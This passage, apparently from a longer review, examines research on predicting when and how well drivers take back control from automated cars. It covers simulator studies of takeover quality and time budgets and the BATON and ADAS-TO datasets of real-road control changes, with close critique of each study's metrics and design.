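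The researchers derived an adaptive rule from these answers. The car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Because the added time drops abruptly at 3 seconds, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A typical prediction error is easily large enough to put a driver on the wrong side of the 3-second cutoff.

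The researchers then compared the budgets the rule would have given with the budgets drivers said they wanted. The rule's average error was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget, and its root-mean-square error was 16 percent smaller. However, a longer fixed budget, such as 8 or 9 seconds, would probably also have come closer than 7 seconds to what the drivers wanted. The rule had a further advantage because its buffers came from the same drivers' answers.

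The study shows that the rule comes closer than a 7-second budget to what drivers asked for. Nobody drove with the adaptive budgets, so the study did not measure their effect on safety or comfort.

Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds drove more smoothly and felt safer, but the experiment also does not establish that this buffer is best. The budget was always 7 seconds, so a driver had a 6-second buffer only if she responded within one second. Skilled drivers and those in easy traffic would respond sooner and drive better, whatever the buffer. The benefit seemed to level off between 5 and 6 seconds, but hardly anyone could have had a longer buffer, so the data cannot show whether 8 seconds would be better.

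An adaptive rule also has to deal with a feedback loop, because a longer budget makes drivers take longer. Gold's equation can show how large the effect is. The 46-year-old on the empty motorway takes 2.9 seconds with a 7-second budget, so adding a 5-second buffer gives a budget of 7.9 seconds. With 7.9 seconds available, however, the predicted takeover time rises to 3.2, which leaves a buffer of only 4.7. To find a budget that really leaves 5 seconds, the car can solve

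time budget = 0.595 + 0.329 × time budget + 5

where 0.595 is the part of the takeover time that does not depend on the budget. The answer is 8.3 seconds. The loop therefore adds less than half a second here, but a model that predicts takeover time without using the budget as an input would miss it.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* summarises an experiment by Li and colleagues that tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Participants completed every takeover and liked 4 seconds best. Liang and colleagues instead describe 4 seconds as the shortest buffer that met a collision limit the researchers had set in advance. Both accounts favour a shorter buffer than the 5 to 6 seconds the later experiment suggested.

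To show that better predictions cause better takeovers, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to either budgets based on predictions or a fixed budget of the same average length. Otherwise, any benefit could come from giving drivers more time. Comparing buffers does not provide this evidence, and neither do the preferences in the 2025 experiment or the pooled models.

A car can give the driver more time to take over only if the problem is detected early enough, so Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

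Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, propose setting the budget from past takeovers instead of a trained equation. The car would search its records for situations with a similar driver, task and traffic, pick the one that went best and reuse its time budget. Afterwards, if the takeover had not gone well enough, the car would correct the stored budget:

revised budget = reused budget + (observed takeover time − takeover time in the earlier case)

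If the car reused a budget of 8 seconds from a driver who had needed 2.5 seconds, and the new driver needed 4, it would add the 1.5-second difference and store 9.5 seconds for the next similar case. The correction would help only later drivers, because the new driver would already have been given 8 seconds.

When the records contain nothing similar, the car would fall back on a budget of 4 seconds. This gives drivers the least help in the situations the car has the least data on, though Mostafavi and colleagues call it conservative. In the simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues, it took about 4 seconds for 90 percent of highly distracted drivers just to look at the road. The researchers are still testing the proposal and have not published results.

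### Letting a prediction choose the signal

A prediction can also change the form of a request. *Machine learning agent to recommend the best modality for takeover* describes a program that chooses among three combinations of signals: vibration with a dashboard symbol, a beep with the symbol, or all three together. A model predicts how well the takeover would go with each combination, and the program picks the one with the best predicted result.

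The data came from 15 people who each took over nine times during a 50-minute simulator drive. The model used their heart activity, breathing and skin conductance from the 90 seconds before each request, along with the conditions outside. The measure of takeover quality combined reaction time with the largest steering angle. After removing outliers, the researchers had 80 requests left for training and testing.

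The model's mean squared error was 40 percent lower than that of always guessing the average, so its root-mean-square error was about 22 percent lower. The program recommended the three combinations in 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent of cases. Those shares could come from as few as eight requests, so the preference for one combination could easily be due to chance.

The choice of signal changed the predicted quality by only about 5 percent on average. The pooled experiments suggest this is because all three combinations already included a sound or a vibration. In those experiments, the large difference in takeover time was between purely visual signals and signals that the driver could hear or feel. No driver received a request that the program had chosen, so the improvement is only a prediction.

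## Simulator experiments that predict how well a driver takes over

A fast takeover is not always a good one, so several research groups have trained models to predict takeover quality. They used driving simulators, where every participant can meet the same obstacle at the same distance. Their results differ widely. One paper reports accuracies of up to 96 percent, while another describes a model that explains about 10 percent of the variation between takeovers. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers trained their models to predict and how they counted errors.

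### Body signals, gaze and the road scene in one model

In *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2020), Du, Zhou and colleagues trained the random forest mentioned earlier, which reached an accuracy of 84.3 percent and an F1 of 64.0 percent. They pooled two experiments at the University of Michigan in which 142 students, about 23 years old on average, used a simulated Level 3 car. They lost 13 participants to equipment faults, leaving 129 drivers and 828 takeovers.

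The drivers met cyclists, roadworks, a swerving vehicle, a police car on the shoulder, and curves where the lane markings vanished or a sensor failed. One experiment varied the oncoming traffic (none or 15 vehicles per kilometre) and the time budget (4 or 7 seconds). The other compared speeds of 35 and 60 miles per hour, with the request always coming 100 metres before the hazard, which left about 6.4 and 3.7 seconds respectively. Before each request, the drivers spent about 90 seconds on a visual memory task on a tablet, so their eyes were off the road and their hands off the wheel. The automation switched off at the moment of the request, which is harsher than a real Level 3 system should be.

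The model received 37 numbers for each takeover. Most summarised the driver's heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements just before the takeover request. Only three described the situation: whether there was traffic, whether the time budget was short or long, and whether the driver would have to change lanes or stay in lane.

Du and colleagues labelled a takeover bad if it involved a collision or if any one of several measures was more than two standard deviations worse than average. They measured reaction time and the strongest acceleration in every takeover, as well as the smallest time to collision for lane changes and how much the car wandered in its lane for lane keeping. This gave 109 bad takeovers and 719 good ones.

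The rule rates each takeover relative to the others in the group, so it would label the least smooth ones as bad even if all the drivers were excellent. If half the group drove dangerously, it would miss most of those drivers unless they crashed.

The researchers split the data soundly by training on 116 drivers, testing on the other 13, and rotating the groups until they had tested on every driver. They balanced the classes only in the training data.

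The model was slightly less accurate than always predicting "good", which would have been right 86.8 percent of the time. Its precision of 64.5 percent and recall of 63.9 percent fit its accuracy only if both are averages over the good and bad classes. Those averages imply that the model caught about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers and raised about 60 false warnings.

If a car had allowed only the takeovers that this model approved, about 9.5 percent of them would still have gone badly, compared with 13.2 percent if it had allowed them all. That is an improvement, but still far above the 2 percent that the earlier threshold of 0.980 would allow.

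### Why DeepTake's scores are so much higher

DeepTake, a system by Pakdamanian and colleagues, predicts whether the driver will take over, how quickly, and how well. Its inputs include gaze, heart rate, skin conductance, the driver's current task, the car's movements, and answers to a questionnaire about stress and workload. A neural network with three small hidden layers makes each prediction. The table compares DeepTake's accuracy with that of two of the other models the researchers trained.

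| Prediction | DeepTake | Best other model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver takes over | 96% | 92% | 75% |
| Takeover time, in three classes | 93% | 73% | 44% |
| Takeover quality, in three classes | 83% | 82% | 53% |

The prediction of whether a driver took over has the most impressive figure, 96 percent, but is the least useful. Drivers counted as taking over if they pressed the two buttons on the steering wheel. Many of the alarms were deliberately false, so a driver who looked up, saw a clear road and sensibly ignored the alarm would get the same label as one who never noticed it.

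Accuracy in predicting takeover time fell from 93 to 77 percent when the researchers divided the times into five classes instead of three. The three-class version groups a driver who needs 2.7 seconds with one who needs 6, although that difference is nearly half of a 7-second budget.

The takeovers were also easier than those in the Michigan experiments, with no surrounding traffic and an alarm that sounded about 13 seconds before the obstacle. Pakdamanian and colleagues told their participants to stay attentive because they were responsible for safety throughout, whereas Du and colleagues told theirs that they did not need to monitor the road.

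Even the F1 scores are calculated differently. For takeover quality, Pakdamanian and colleagues' DeepTake has an F1 of 0.78 and Du and colleagues' Michigan model has 0.64, but DeepTake's score weights each class by how common it is. With the same weighting, the Michigan model's F1 would be about 0.84, and a program that always answered "good" would get 0.81.

The DeepTake paper describes its data split in two ways. The first is a random division of the labelled data, with 70 percent for training and 15 percent each for validation and testing. The second is cross-validation within the training data that keeps all of each driver's data together. If the random division produced the final scores and was applied to individual readings, the test would have been far too easy. The simulator recorded the car's movements only 20 times a second, so among an event's 2,560 readings, about 13 consecutive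 readings at a time would share the same vehicle data. The questionnaire answers would also help the network recognise each of the 17 drivers.

Near copies of the test data usually help a random forest as well, yet the random forest in the table scored only 44 percent for takeover time. Leakage may therefore not be the whole explanation, or it may have helped the neural network more.

The distance to the hazard may also have leaked which alarms were false. The model received this distance but not the type of alarm, and Pakdamanian and colleagues do not explain what value the distance took when there was no hazard. If it was blank and they filled it in with an average, as they did for other missing values, the network could have learned to recognise false alarms from that value.

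### Ten percent of the variation, or more than half

*Predicting Takeover Quality in Conditionally Autonomous Vehicles based on Takeover Request Modalities* (de Salis, Meteier and colleagues, 2022) reports the lowest score. Its set-up matches the one used for the program described earlier, which chooses the form of a takeover request, and the two papers probably use the same recordings. Each obstacle appeared about 7 seconds ahead, and about half of the 15 drivers drove in heavy rain and poor light.

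De Salis and colleagues' model used the same kinds of body signals, but not gaze. It predicted the same combination of reaction time and steering angle, rather than sorting takeovers into good and bad.

A common score for such a model is R-squared, the share of the variation that it explains:

R² = 1 − model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average

According to the abstract, the best model is a neural network, with an error of 0.0538 and an R² of 0.104. These two figures are consistent, because always guessing the average gives an error of 0.0600. But in the paper's results table, the best model is a random forest with an error of 0.0261, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.57. The paper does not explain the contradiction, so it is unclear whether the best model accounts for about a tenth of the variation or more than half.

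The higher figure needs more caution. The 15 drivers should have supplied 135 cases, but the final data contain only 80. The missing cases may include some of the worst takeovers, which are the most important to predict. The researchers also tried four kinds of model with many settings each, and with only 80 cases, one combination can easily do well by luck.

Du and colleagues' random forest, with an accuracy of 84.3 percent, is better than the model with an R² of 0.104, but by less than those figures suggest. They can be compared by assuming that takeover quality and a model's predictions both follow bell curves, and that the worst 13.2 percent of takeovers count as bad. If a model explains 10.4 percent of the variation and flags the 13.2 percent of takeovers it predicts will be worst, it will be about 81 percent accurate and identify about 27 percent of the bad ones. On the same assumptions,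 the random forest would explain a little under 30 percent of the variation.

| | Drivers | Cases | What the model predicts | Test data | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 129 | 828 | Unusually poor takeover or not | New drivers | 84.3% accuracy |
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | 17 | 765 | Sideways movement, in three classes | Unclear | 83% accuracy |
| de Salis and colleagues | 15 | 80 | Reaction time and steering in one number | Cross-validation | R² of 0.104 or about 0.57 |

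Changing the label can also change the score within one research group. De Salis and colleagues cite another model by Du's group, which predicted how drivers rated their own takeovers and reached an F1 of 70.1 percent. Du and colleagues describe a study of 81 drivers by Braunagel and colleagues, whose model predicted takeover quality with 79 percent accuracy from the driver's type of task, glances at the road, and human ratings of the situation's complexity. Du and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to tell a driver who is reading from one who is watching the road. Everyone in their own experiments did the same kind of task, so Du's model had to distinguish smaller differences.

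### General and personal models

People differ in how much they sweat and how fast their hearts beat, so a model might do better if it learned what is normal for one driver. *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), a report from the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research charity, compared general models with personalised ones. Its 32 participants played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car until the automation reached its limits.

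The researchers concluded that personalised models have great potential to raise accuracy, though the report's summary does not give the size of the gain. Such a comparison is easy to bias because a personalised model already has data from the driver, while a general model may have none. In that case, part of any gain comes from the extra data. A fair test would give both models data from the same earlier takeovers and compare their predictions for later ones.

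The earlier takeovers are also scarce. If 13 percent of takeovers go badly, as in the Michigan data, a driver's first 20 will include only two or three bad ones. Twenty takeovers are enough to learn a driver's usual heart rate but hardly enough to learn what precedes her mistakes. A practical compromise would be to train a general model on many drivers and adjust only its baselines for each owner.

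Skin conductance was the most useful type of signal in the AAA Foundation's study, followed by heart rate. Skin conductance also topped Du and colleagues' ranking. The AAA Foundation study got its best results with 11 seconds of data from before the takeover. Du and colleagues tried every length from 1 to 30 seconds and found that 3 seconds did about as well as 11. They recommend 3 because a shorter window is more practical in a moving car.

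### Ten measures of one takeover

A single label does not show which part of a takeover went wrong, so Liang and colleagues predicted ten measures separately for the 466 simulator takeovers described earlier. They first used boosted trees with only lasting characteristics of the driver as inputs, such as age, experience and driving style, and then added one of two sets of data about the driver's state of mind.

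*Situational awareness* covered how alert the driver had felt before the request, how well they understood the scene, and where they had been looking. *Spare capacity* is the difference between what the driver feels able to do and what the task seems to demand. Liang and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire and a second set of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much each addition changed the root-mean-square error for nine of the ten measures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

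| What the model predicts | With awareness | With spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | −9.2%* | −2.8% |
| Time to look back at the road | −9.7%* | −1.2% |
| Takeover time | −5.6%* | −11.8%* |
| How risky the takeover felt | −13.0%* | −25.9%* |
| Satisfaction with own driving | −16.3%* | −37.1%* |
| Smallest time to collision | +0.8% | −3.0% |
| Hardest steering | −3.4% | −10.0%* |
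| Hardest acceleration | −0.7% | −13.9%* |
| Hardest braking | −2.6% | −13.1%* |

Awareness mainly helped to predict quick reactions, such as looking up, while spare capacity helped more to predict what the driver did next. A camera system that detects whether a driver is alert could therefore be good at predicting how soon she will press the button but bad at predicting how hard she will brake.

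Neither addition significantly improved the prediction of the smallest time to collision, the measure in the table closest to an actual crash. Lasting characteristics alone predicted the tenth measure, whether drivers felt they had enough time, about as well as the fuller models did.

These results are better for explaining takeovers than for predicting them, because they rely partly on data that would not be available before a takeover request is sent. Drivers answered the spare-capacity questions after each takeover, and a driver who has just had to brake hard will probably rate her ability lower. Some of the eye-tracking data, such as how long she took to check her side mirror, also seem to come from after the request.

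Liang and colleagues do not report keeping all of a driver's takeovers in the same cross-validation fold either. With 57 drivers, a combination of age, experience and yearly mileage can identify a person, so even the basic models may have matched test takeovers to drivers in the training data.

### Whether the driver or the traffic matters more

The studies so far suggest that knowing the driver's state improves predictions. The 2026 experiment by Azimi and colleagues at Villanova University seems to conflict with this, because the type of hazard mattered more than the driver's secondary task.

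The 38 drivers, aged 28 on average, each took over six times. They faced two hazards, a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stationary car blocking the left lane. They faced each hazard once with no extra task, once during a conversation and once while doing a spoken memory exercise. For drivers with no extra task, the table gives the estimates and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference.

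| | Pedestrian | Crash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first input to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s | 8.6 s | −6.5 s (−8.9 to −4.1) |
| Average deceleration | 3.3 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² | −1.2 (−1.8 to −0.6) |
| Unevenness of braking | 2.1 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | −0.9 (−1.3 to −0.6) |
| Separate braking actions | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 (−0.7 to −0.2) |

The tasks had hardly any effect on the time needed to clear the hazard. When the hazard was a pedestrian, a conversation shortened that time by 0.4 seconds (interval from 2.8 seconds shorter to 2.0 seconds longer), and the memory exercise lengthened it by 0.05 seconds (interval from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer). Effects of a second or two are still possible, but none as large as the effect of the hazard.

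It is less clear that the hazard changed how *well* people drove. A pedestrian standing in the road calls for hard braking, while a driver can steer around a crashed car, so the difference partly reflects correct responses to different hazards. Timing also began at the driver's first input, so a four-second delay in looking up from a task would not count against the driver.

Practice may also explain some of the quicker and steadier responses to the crash, because drivers always encountered the pedestrian first. In the pooled experiments described earlier, drivers responded about one second faster the second time they took over.

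The braking data are also coarse. The simulator recorded the car's movements once a second, and the researchers then smoothed the speed over five readings. They counted any deceleration lasting at least a tenth of a second as a separate braking action, but a brief press of the pedal could fall between two readings.

The secondary tasks were also mild, since both left the eyes and hands free, unlike texting or playing Tetris. Azimi and colleagues suggest that some drivers may have neglected the tasks because they expected a takeover. If so, those drivers were mostly watching the road, like the drivers they were compared with.

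The tasks still had some effect, depending on the hazard. With a crash ahead, drivers who had been talking or doing the memory exercise slowed by a total of about 12 to 13 metres per second through braking, compared with about 18 for drivers with no task. With a pedestrian ahead, the totals were similar in all three conditions, at 21 to 23. The lighter braking could mean that the drivers were calmer or less careful. Du and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding by Zeeb and colleagues that heavy mental load made drivers slower and less controlled when they had to steer but not when they had to brake.

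Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, offer evidence that the driver's state matters. Each of their 42 drivers took over 21 times, once for every combination of three scenes (a motorway exit, an accident and fog) and seven task conditions. These tasks were also spoken, but here the researchers checked that drivers were doing them. Drivers answered 98.5 percent correctly in the easiest memory task and 76.3 percent in the hardest.

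Wang and colleagues analysed the results with a *structural equation model*, a set of linked regressions that can include variables that aren't measured directly, such as trust. They allowed for differences between scenes and between drivers. Drivers who trusted the automation more took over better, and those with a higher workload took longer to take over. Heart, skin, breathing and eye data were linked to takeover quality only indirectly, through trust and workload.

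This helps explain why body signals are hard to use. A racing heart might come from a demanding task or from distrust of the car, and the two may affect the takeover differently. However, the drivers filled in the questionnaires after each takeover. The researchers reminded them to describe how they had felt beforehand, but a clumsy takeover could still have affected how much they remembered trusting the car.

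These findings do not necessarily conflict, because how much a factor seems to matter depends on how much it varies in the experiment. If the hazard and the driver's state act independently,

variation in quality = h² × variation in hazard + d² × variation in driver state + everything else

where h and d are the strengths of the two effects. Suppose the effects are equally strong. If the hazards in an experiment vary four times as much as the drivers' states, the hazard will explain four times as much of the result.

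Azimi and colleagues combined two very different hazards with mild tasks, which tends to make the hazard look more important than the task. Liang and colleagues used the same crash ahead every time, so only the traffic and the drivers could vary, but they left traffic density out of their models. The drivers' ratings of how demanding the takeover was may therefore have partly reflected the traffic, and the models would have attributed that effect to the driver.

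Du and colleagues made the fairest comparison. They varied the situation and recorded the driver's state in the same takeovers, retrained their random forest with different inputs, and tested on new drivers. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published scores, as before.

| Inputs | Accuracy | F1 | Bad takeovers caught, of 109 | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 75.8% | 61.1% | about 52 | about 143 |
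| Driver only | 77.0% | 56.3% | about 33 | about 114 |
| Situation and gaze | 81.8% | 61.5% | about 38 | about 80 |
| Everything | 84.3% | 64.0% | about 39 | about 60 |

Data about the driver matter slightly more than data about the situation when models are judged by accuracy, but less when they are judged by F1. This is because, by the estimates, the three facts about the situation caught more of the bad takeovers than any other set of inputs but also produced many false warnings. Adding data about the driver removed more than half of the false warnings, but the model then missed about 13 bad takeovers that the simpler model had caught. A stricter threshold might recover some of them.

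The comparison may have favoured the situation over the driver's state, because the researchers used different measures for lane changes and lane keeping. If takeovers were labelled bad more often under one set of measures, the model could have learned to predict that label from the type of scene alone. The drivers' states also varied less than they would on real roads, since everyone was young, sober and doing the same kind of task. The driver's state would matter much more if the driver were drunk or asleep.

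A car can monitor its driver's state all the time, but it may not detect a hazard until the last moment. Azimi and colleagues propose earlier or more urgent requests for moving hazards such as pedestrians. A more urgent sound is feasible, but a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly leaves no time for an earlier request. The car could use the driver's state well in advance to judge how much unexpected trouble the driver could handle, and use the traffic to judge how likely that trouble is.

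### What simulators can and cannot show

Simulators let researchers safely repeat the same dangerous scene for every driver, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car, and change one thing at a time. Researchers can also balance the order of tasks and traffic conditions so that practice and tiredness affect each about equally. If workload then differs between tasks, the task is the likely cause. This is harder to establish from recordings of ordinary driving, because people tend to pick up their phones when the road is quiet.

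The same control makes simulators unreliable for estimating how often takeovers fail. Researchers choose the hazards and the time budgets, so the 13.2 percent of bad takeovers in the Michigan data depends on those choices and on a relative label. Probabilities that are well calibrated in such an experiment would need recalibrating for any other mix of situations.

Participants also know that a request is coming. DeepTake's drivers went through 45 events in about an hour, and Wang and colleagues' drivers took over about every three minutes. Du and colleagues kept participants absorbed in the memory task by promising an extra 20 dollars to the ten who did best at it, while a crash had no real consequences for them. These influences work in opposite directions, and their net effect on real roads is uncertain.

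Prediction is also easier in a simulator, because the software provides the exact distance to every obstacle and specifies whether the scene calls for a lane change. A real car has to estimate both with sensors that rain or a dirty lens can impair. Du and colleagues' model used the type of upcoming manoeuvre as an input, and its score would probably fall without that information.

None of these prediction studies let a model decide when to send a takeover request. Their results show which takeovers a model would have predicted to go badly, but not how those drivers would have done if the car had sent the request ten seconds later. Researchers could test this in a simulator by replaying the same scene for different drivers and letting the model time the request for a random half of them.

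The AAA Foundation's report includes a small experiment of this kind, though it tested a driver aid instead of the timing. A red box appeared around the side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot. Each of the 12 participants tried a flashing box, a steady box and no box. With the flashing box, drivers were less likely to collide with a second hazard while taking over. Twelve people are too few to show how large the benefit is, but the experiment measured collisions under different designs, and an accuracy score can't replace that measurement.

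## Recordings of control changes on real roads

Recordings of everyday driving show control passing between people and cars in real traffic, where no researcher has arranged a hazard or told the driver to expect a takeover. But drivers usually choose when the change happens, so a model trained on the recordings learns their habits and plans along with anything it learns about safety.

### What BATON recorded

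For BATON, Wang and colleagues gathered 204.9 hours of recordings from 781 drives by 173 people in 108 models of car. They started with five drivers in Tampa, Florida, and then asked for recordings from users of *openpilot*, open-source driver-assistance software that can steer many ordinary cars while the driver supervises. The software runs on a small device behind the windscreen, which also makes the synchronised recordings of the road, the cabin and the car described earlier.

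The benchmark uses a fixed subset of 565 drives, totaling 162.1 hours, by 150 drivers in 99 car models. It contains 1,800 engagements and 1,793 takeovers, an average of one change of control every 2.7 minutes.

The automation varies much less than the cars. Of the changes, 96 percent were in cars where openpilot steered and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, handled the speed. Five drivers supplied 31 percent of the hours, and 80 of the 150 supplied less than half an hour each. People who fit such a device to their own car are probably keener on automation than most drivers.

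BATON counts the automation as on while it controls either the steering or the speed. A driver who switches off the steering assistance but leaves the cruise control running therefore does not count as having taken over. The researchers also filtered out brief changes, such as a second or less of automation.

### Three tests with different inputs

In each test, a model receives five seconds of recording and estimates whether control will change within the next three seconds. The first test is to predict, during manual driving, whether the automation will be engaged.

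The second test is to detect a takeover that may already be under way, and the model is given the pedal and steering signals. The third test is to anticipate a takeover before the driver does anything. For this test, Wang and colleagues withhold six signals that record the driver's braking, accelerating and steering. They also drop every pre-takeover window that ends less than one second before the driver's first action.

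The table gives the AUPRC of one boosted-tree model as the researchers took inputs away.

| Inputs | Engagement | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the automation's own signals | 0.360 | 0.520 |
| Without the automation's signals | 0.222 | 0.478 |
| Also without the driver's actions | – | 0.056 |

Guessing would still score 0.148 for engagements and 0.120 for takeovers, except in the last row, where it would score only 0.035. The model's apparent success at predicting takeovers came mostly from recognising takeovers that had already begun.

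An earlier study, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), supports this. It analysed about 97 hours of trips by two drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, and concluded that even small steering movements and speed changes cause Autopilot to disengage. Drivers can switch Autopilot off by turning the wheel, so a model that relies on steering may be detecting the takeover itself.

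### How much of the drop is real

Part of the fall from 0.478 to 0.056 comes from the change in the test. Dropping the late windows leaves only 92 of the 217 test takeovers, and precision falls when events are rarer. If a model keeps flagging the same shares of events and non-events, its precision changes from p to

new precision = k × p ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

where k is the new odds of an event divided by the old odds. Here k is about 0.27, which turns a precision of 0.478 into about 0.20. AUPRC averages many precisions, and because this formula curves upwards, the true average could only be higher. An equally capable model would therefore still have scored at least 0.20 on the harder test. The drop from there to 0.056 is a real loss of predictive power.

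The small number of takeovers is also not enough to explain the gap between detection and anticipation. Wang and colleagues also calculated a version of AUPRC that counts each takeover once instead of once per window. Its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.31 to 0.44 for detection and 0.019 to 0.041 for anticipation.

They then tried to improve anticipation with longer recordings and larger models.

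| Model | AUPRC for anticipation |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.035 |
| Boosted trees, 5 seconds | 0.056 |
| Boosted trees, 5 seconds, with the driver's posture | 0.070 |
| Boosted trees, 30 seconds | 0.064 |
| Boosted trees, 60 seconds | 0.068 |
| Transformer with video, posture and vehicle data, 60 seconds | 0.061 |
| The same transformer, trained to imitate a better-informed model | 0.070 |

The better-informed model in the last row received the driver's actions during training. The transformer that imitated it did not, but was meant to learn subtler signs of the same takeovers.

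The best scores are twice what guessing would achieve, so the recordings may contain a faint signal, but it is far too weak for a warning system. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings lack the necessary information and suggest adding more detailed gaze tracking or body signals such as heart rate.

A shortage of examples could also have limited the larger models. Only about 40 percent of takeovers have a window early enough for this test, which probably leaves around 500 for training. The same tools worked much better for detection, but a foot on the brake is much easier to learn from a few hundred cases than whatever precedes it.

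### Video helps to predict engagements

Engagements are different because the driver presses a button and seldom makes a telltale movement first. Averaged over three runs, boosted trees using only the car's signals scored 0.236. Adding features from the two cameras raised the score by 42 percent, to 0.335.

Those features come from two networks. The first, V-JEPA2, was already trained on other video and converts each two-second clip into a list of numbers. Wang and colleagues trained the second to forecast the numbers for the following clips. The trees receive its forecasts, their uncertainty, and the errors in its earlier forecasts. A large error means that something unexpected happened, such as a car cutting in.

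The camera features alone scored 0.286, more than the car's signals alone. The video may show, for example, that the driver has finished merging and settled behind a lorry, but the researchers did not establish which scenes the model relied on.

The same features slightly lowered the takeover detection score, from 0.479 to 0.460, whereas measurements of the driver's posture raised it to 0.514. None of the neural networks that combined video with vehicle data scored above 0.398 on detection. Boosted trees are good at finding thresholds in a table of numbers, and the clearest sign of a takeover is a jump in a pedal or steering signal.

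### What one false alarm an hour buys

The table shows the share of events each model detected when Wang and colleagues fixed the number of false alarms per hour.

| Model | 0.5 an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover detection | 26.7% | 28.1% | 29.5% |
| Takeover anticipation, with posture | 1.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Engagement, car's signals only | 3.2% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Engagement, with video | 4.1% | 7.3% | 11.5% |

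The takeover test covers 16.1 hours. At one false alarm an hour, the detector would catch about 61 of the 217 takeovers and raise about 16 false alarms. Most of its alarms would be right, but it would miss about 156 takeovers. At two false alarms an hour, it would catch only about three more. The anticipation model would catch two of 92 takeovers.

For half of the takeovers it caught, the detector raised its first alarm three seconds ahead, the longest lead the test allows. The takeovers it caught were probably unusual, so such early notice may not be typical for a model that depends on the driver's own actions. The detector's event score was 0.72 when only the steering assistance had been on, but 0.05 when the driver took back steering and speed together. Taking back both is closer to a Level 3 takeover, in which the driver has to resume everything at once.

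### openpilot's predictor and general-purpose models

openpilot already contains a predictor of this kind. As it drives, its software estimates the probability that it will soon disengage, over five different periods. Wang and colleagues recovered these estimates for 26 drives, five of them in the test set, and scored the four-second estimate on takeover detection. It reached an AUPRC of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for boosted trees on the same windows.

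The comparison favours the trees because their inputs include pedal and steering signals, which reflect what the driver's feet and hands are doing, while openpilot's driving model works mainly from images of the road. The five drives also seem to have been easy, since the trees scored only 0.479 on the full test set. Comparing the two on anticipation would be fairer, but the five drives contain only three suitable takeovers.

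Wang and colleagues also tested twelve vision-language models without training them for the task. Each model received three still frames per camera from the five-second window and had to give a probability. Some versions of the test added a text description of the car's speed, steering, pedals and distance to the vehicle ahead.

| | Guessing | Best vision-language model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
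| Engagement | 0.147 | 0.195 | 0.335 |
| Takeover detection | 0.120 | 0.202 | 0.514 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best score for takeovers, using both cameras and the text. With the cabin camera alone, the models did little better than guessing, and GPT-4o declined many of those requests. Each test used only 300 windows, with 44 positives for engagements and 36 for takeovers, so small differences between the models mean little.

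These models were well behind the best available by late 2026, so newer ones might score higher. Three frames spread over four seconds can also miss a quick glance or the start of a hand movement, whichever model is used. The trained models also had the advantage of learning from thousands of examples of these drivers' behavior.

### Why the drivers took over

BATON's low anticipation score is less alarming because most of its takeovers happened when the driver wanted them rather than when they were needed. The driver acted just before 92.5 percent of these takeovers. These were Level 2 systems, so the driver could act at any time and for any reason. A warning from the car may have prompted some of these actions, but BATON would still count them as the driver's.

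*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a companion dataset from the same group, gives a better idea of the reasons. It contains 15,659 clips of takeovers by 327 drivers, each running from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. The clips have road video and vehicle signals but no view of the driver, and none appear in BATON. The driver braked first in 39.6 percent of cases, steered first in 25.3 percent and accelerated first in 13.5 percent. In 7.9 percent, several actions began together. In the rest, the software found no action by the driver around the moment of the switch.

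*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) enlarged the dataset to 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and sorted them by what was happening on the road. About two thirds of the clips come from cars using the manufacturer's own system.

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
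| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes, merging or leaving the road | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

About 60 percent of the takeovers involved a turn, a lane change or a stop for traffic control. The categories are approximate, since a second round of labelling matched the first on 79 percent of 325 clips.

Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover context matters*, found something similar with Autopilot and with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Drivers who took over by braking at normal motorway speed were often approaching an exit or slow traffic that they could see coming. In other takeovers, in slow traffic, drivers were reacting to the automation after Super Cruise braked hard or Autopilot made large steering movements.

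To anticipate a turn, a model needs data on where the driver is going. BATON's map data show that a junction is near, but they don't include the destination. Suppose a driver is approaching a supermarket on an empty road, looking ahead. She could safely take over at any point in the next half minute, and a good suitability model would rate that whole period as suitable. But it couldn't predict that she will take over to turn into the supermarket, because it has no data on where she plans to stop.

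The failure to anticipate takeovers in BATON therefore doesn't show that suitability is unpredictable. Nor would predicting every takeover in BATON show that a model can judge suitability, because the model might only have learned that certain drivers always take over at certain junctions, including drivers who do so dangerously late.

### Takeovers that the traffic can explain

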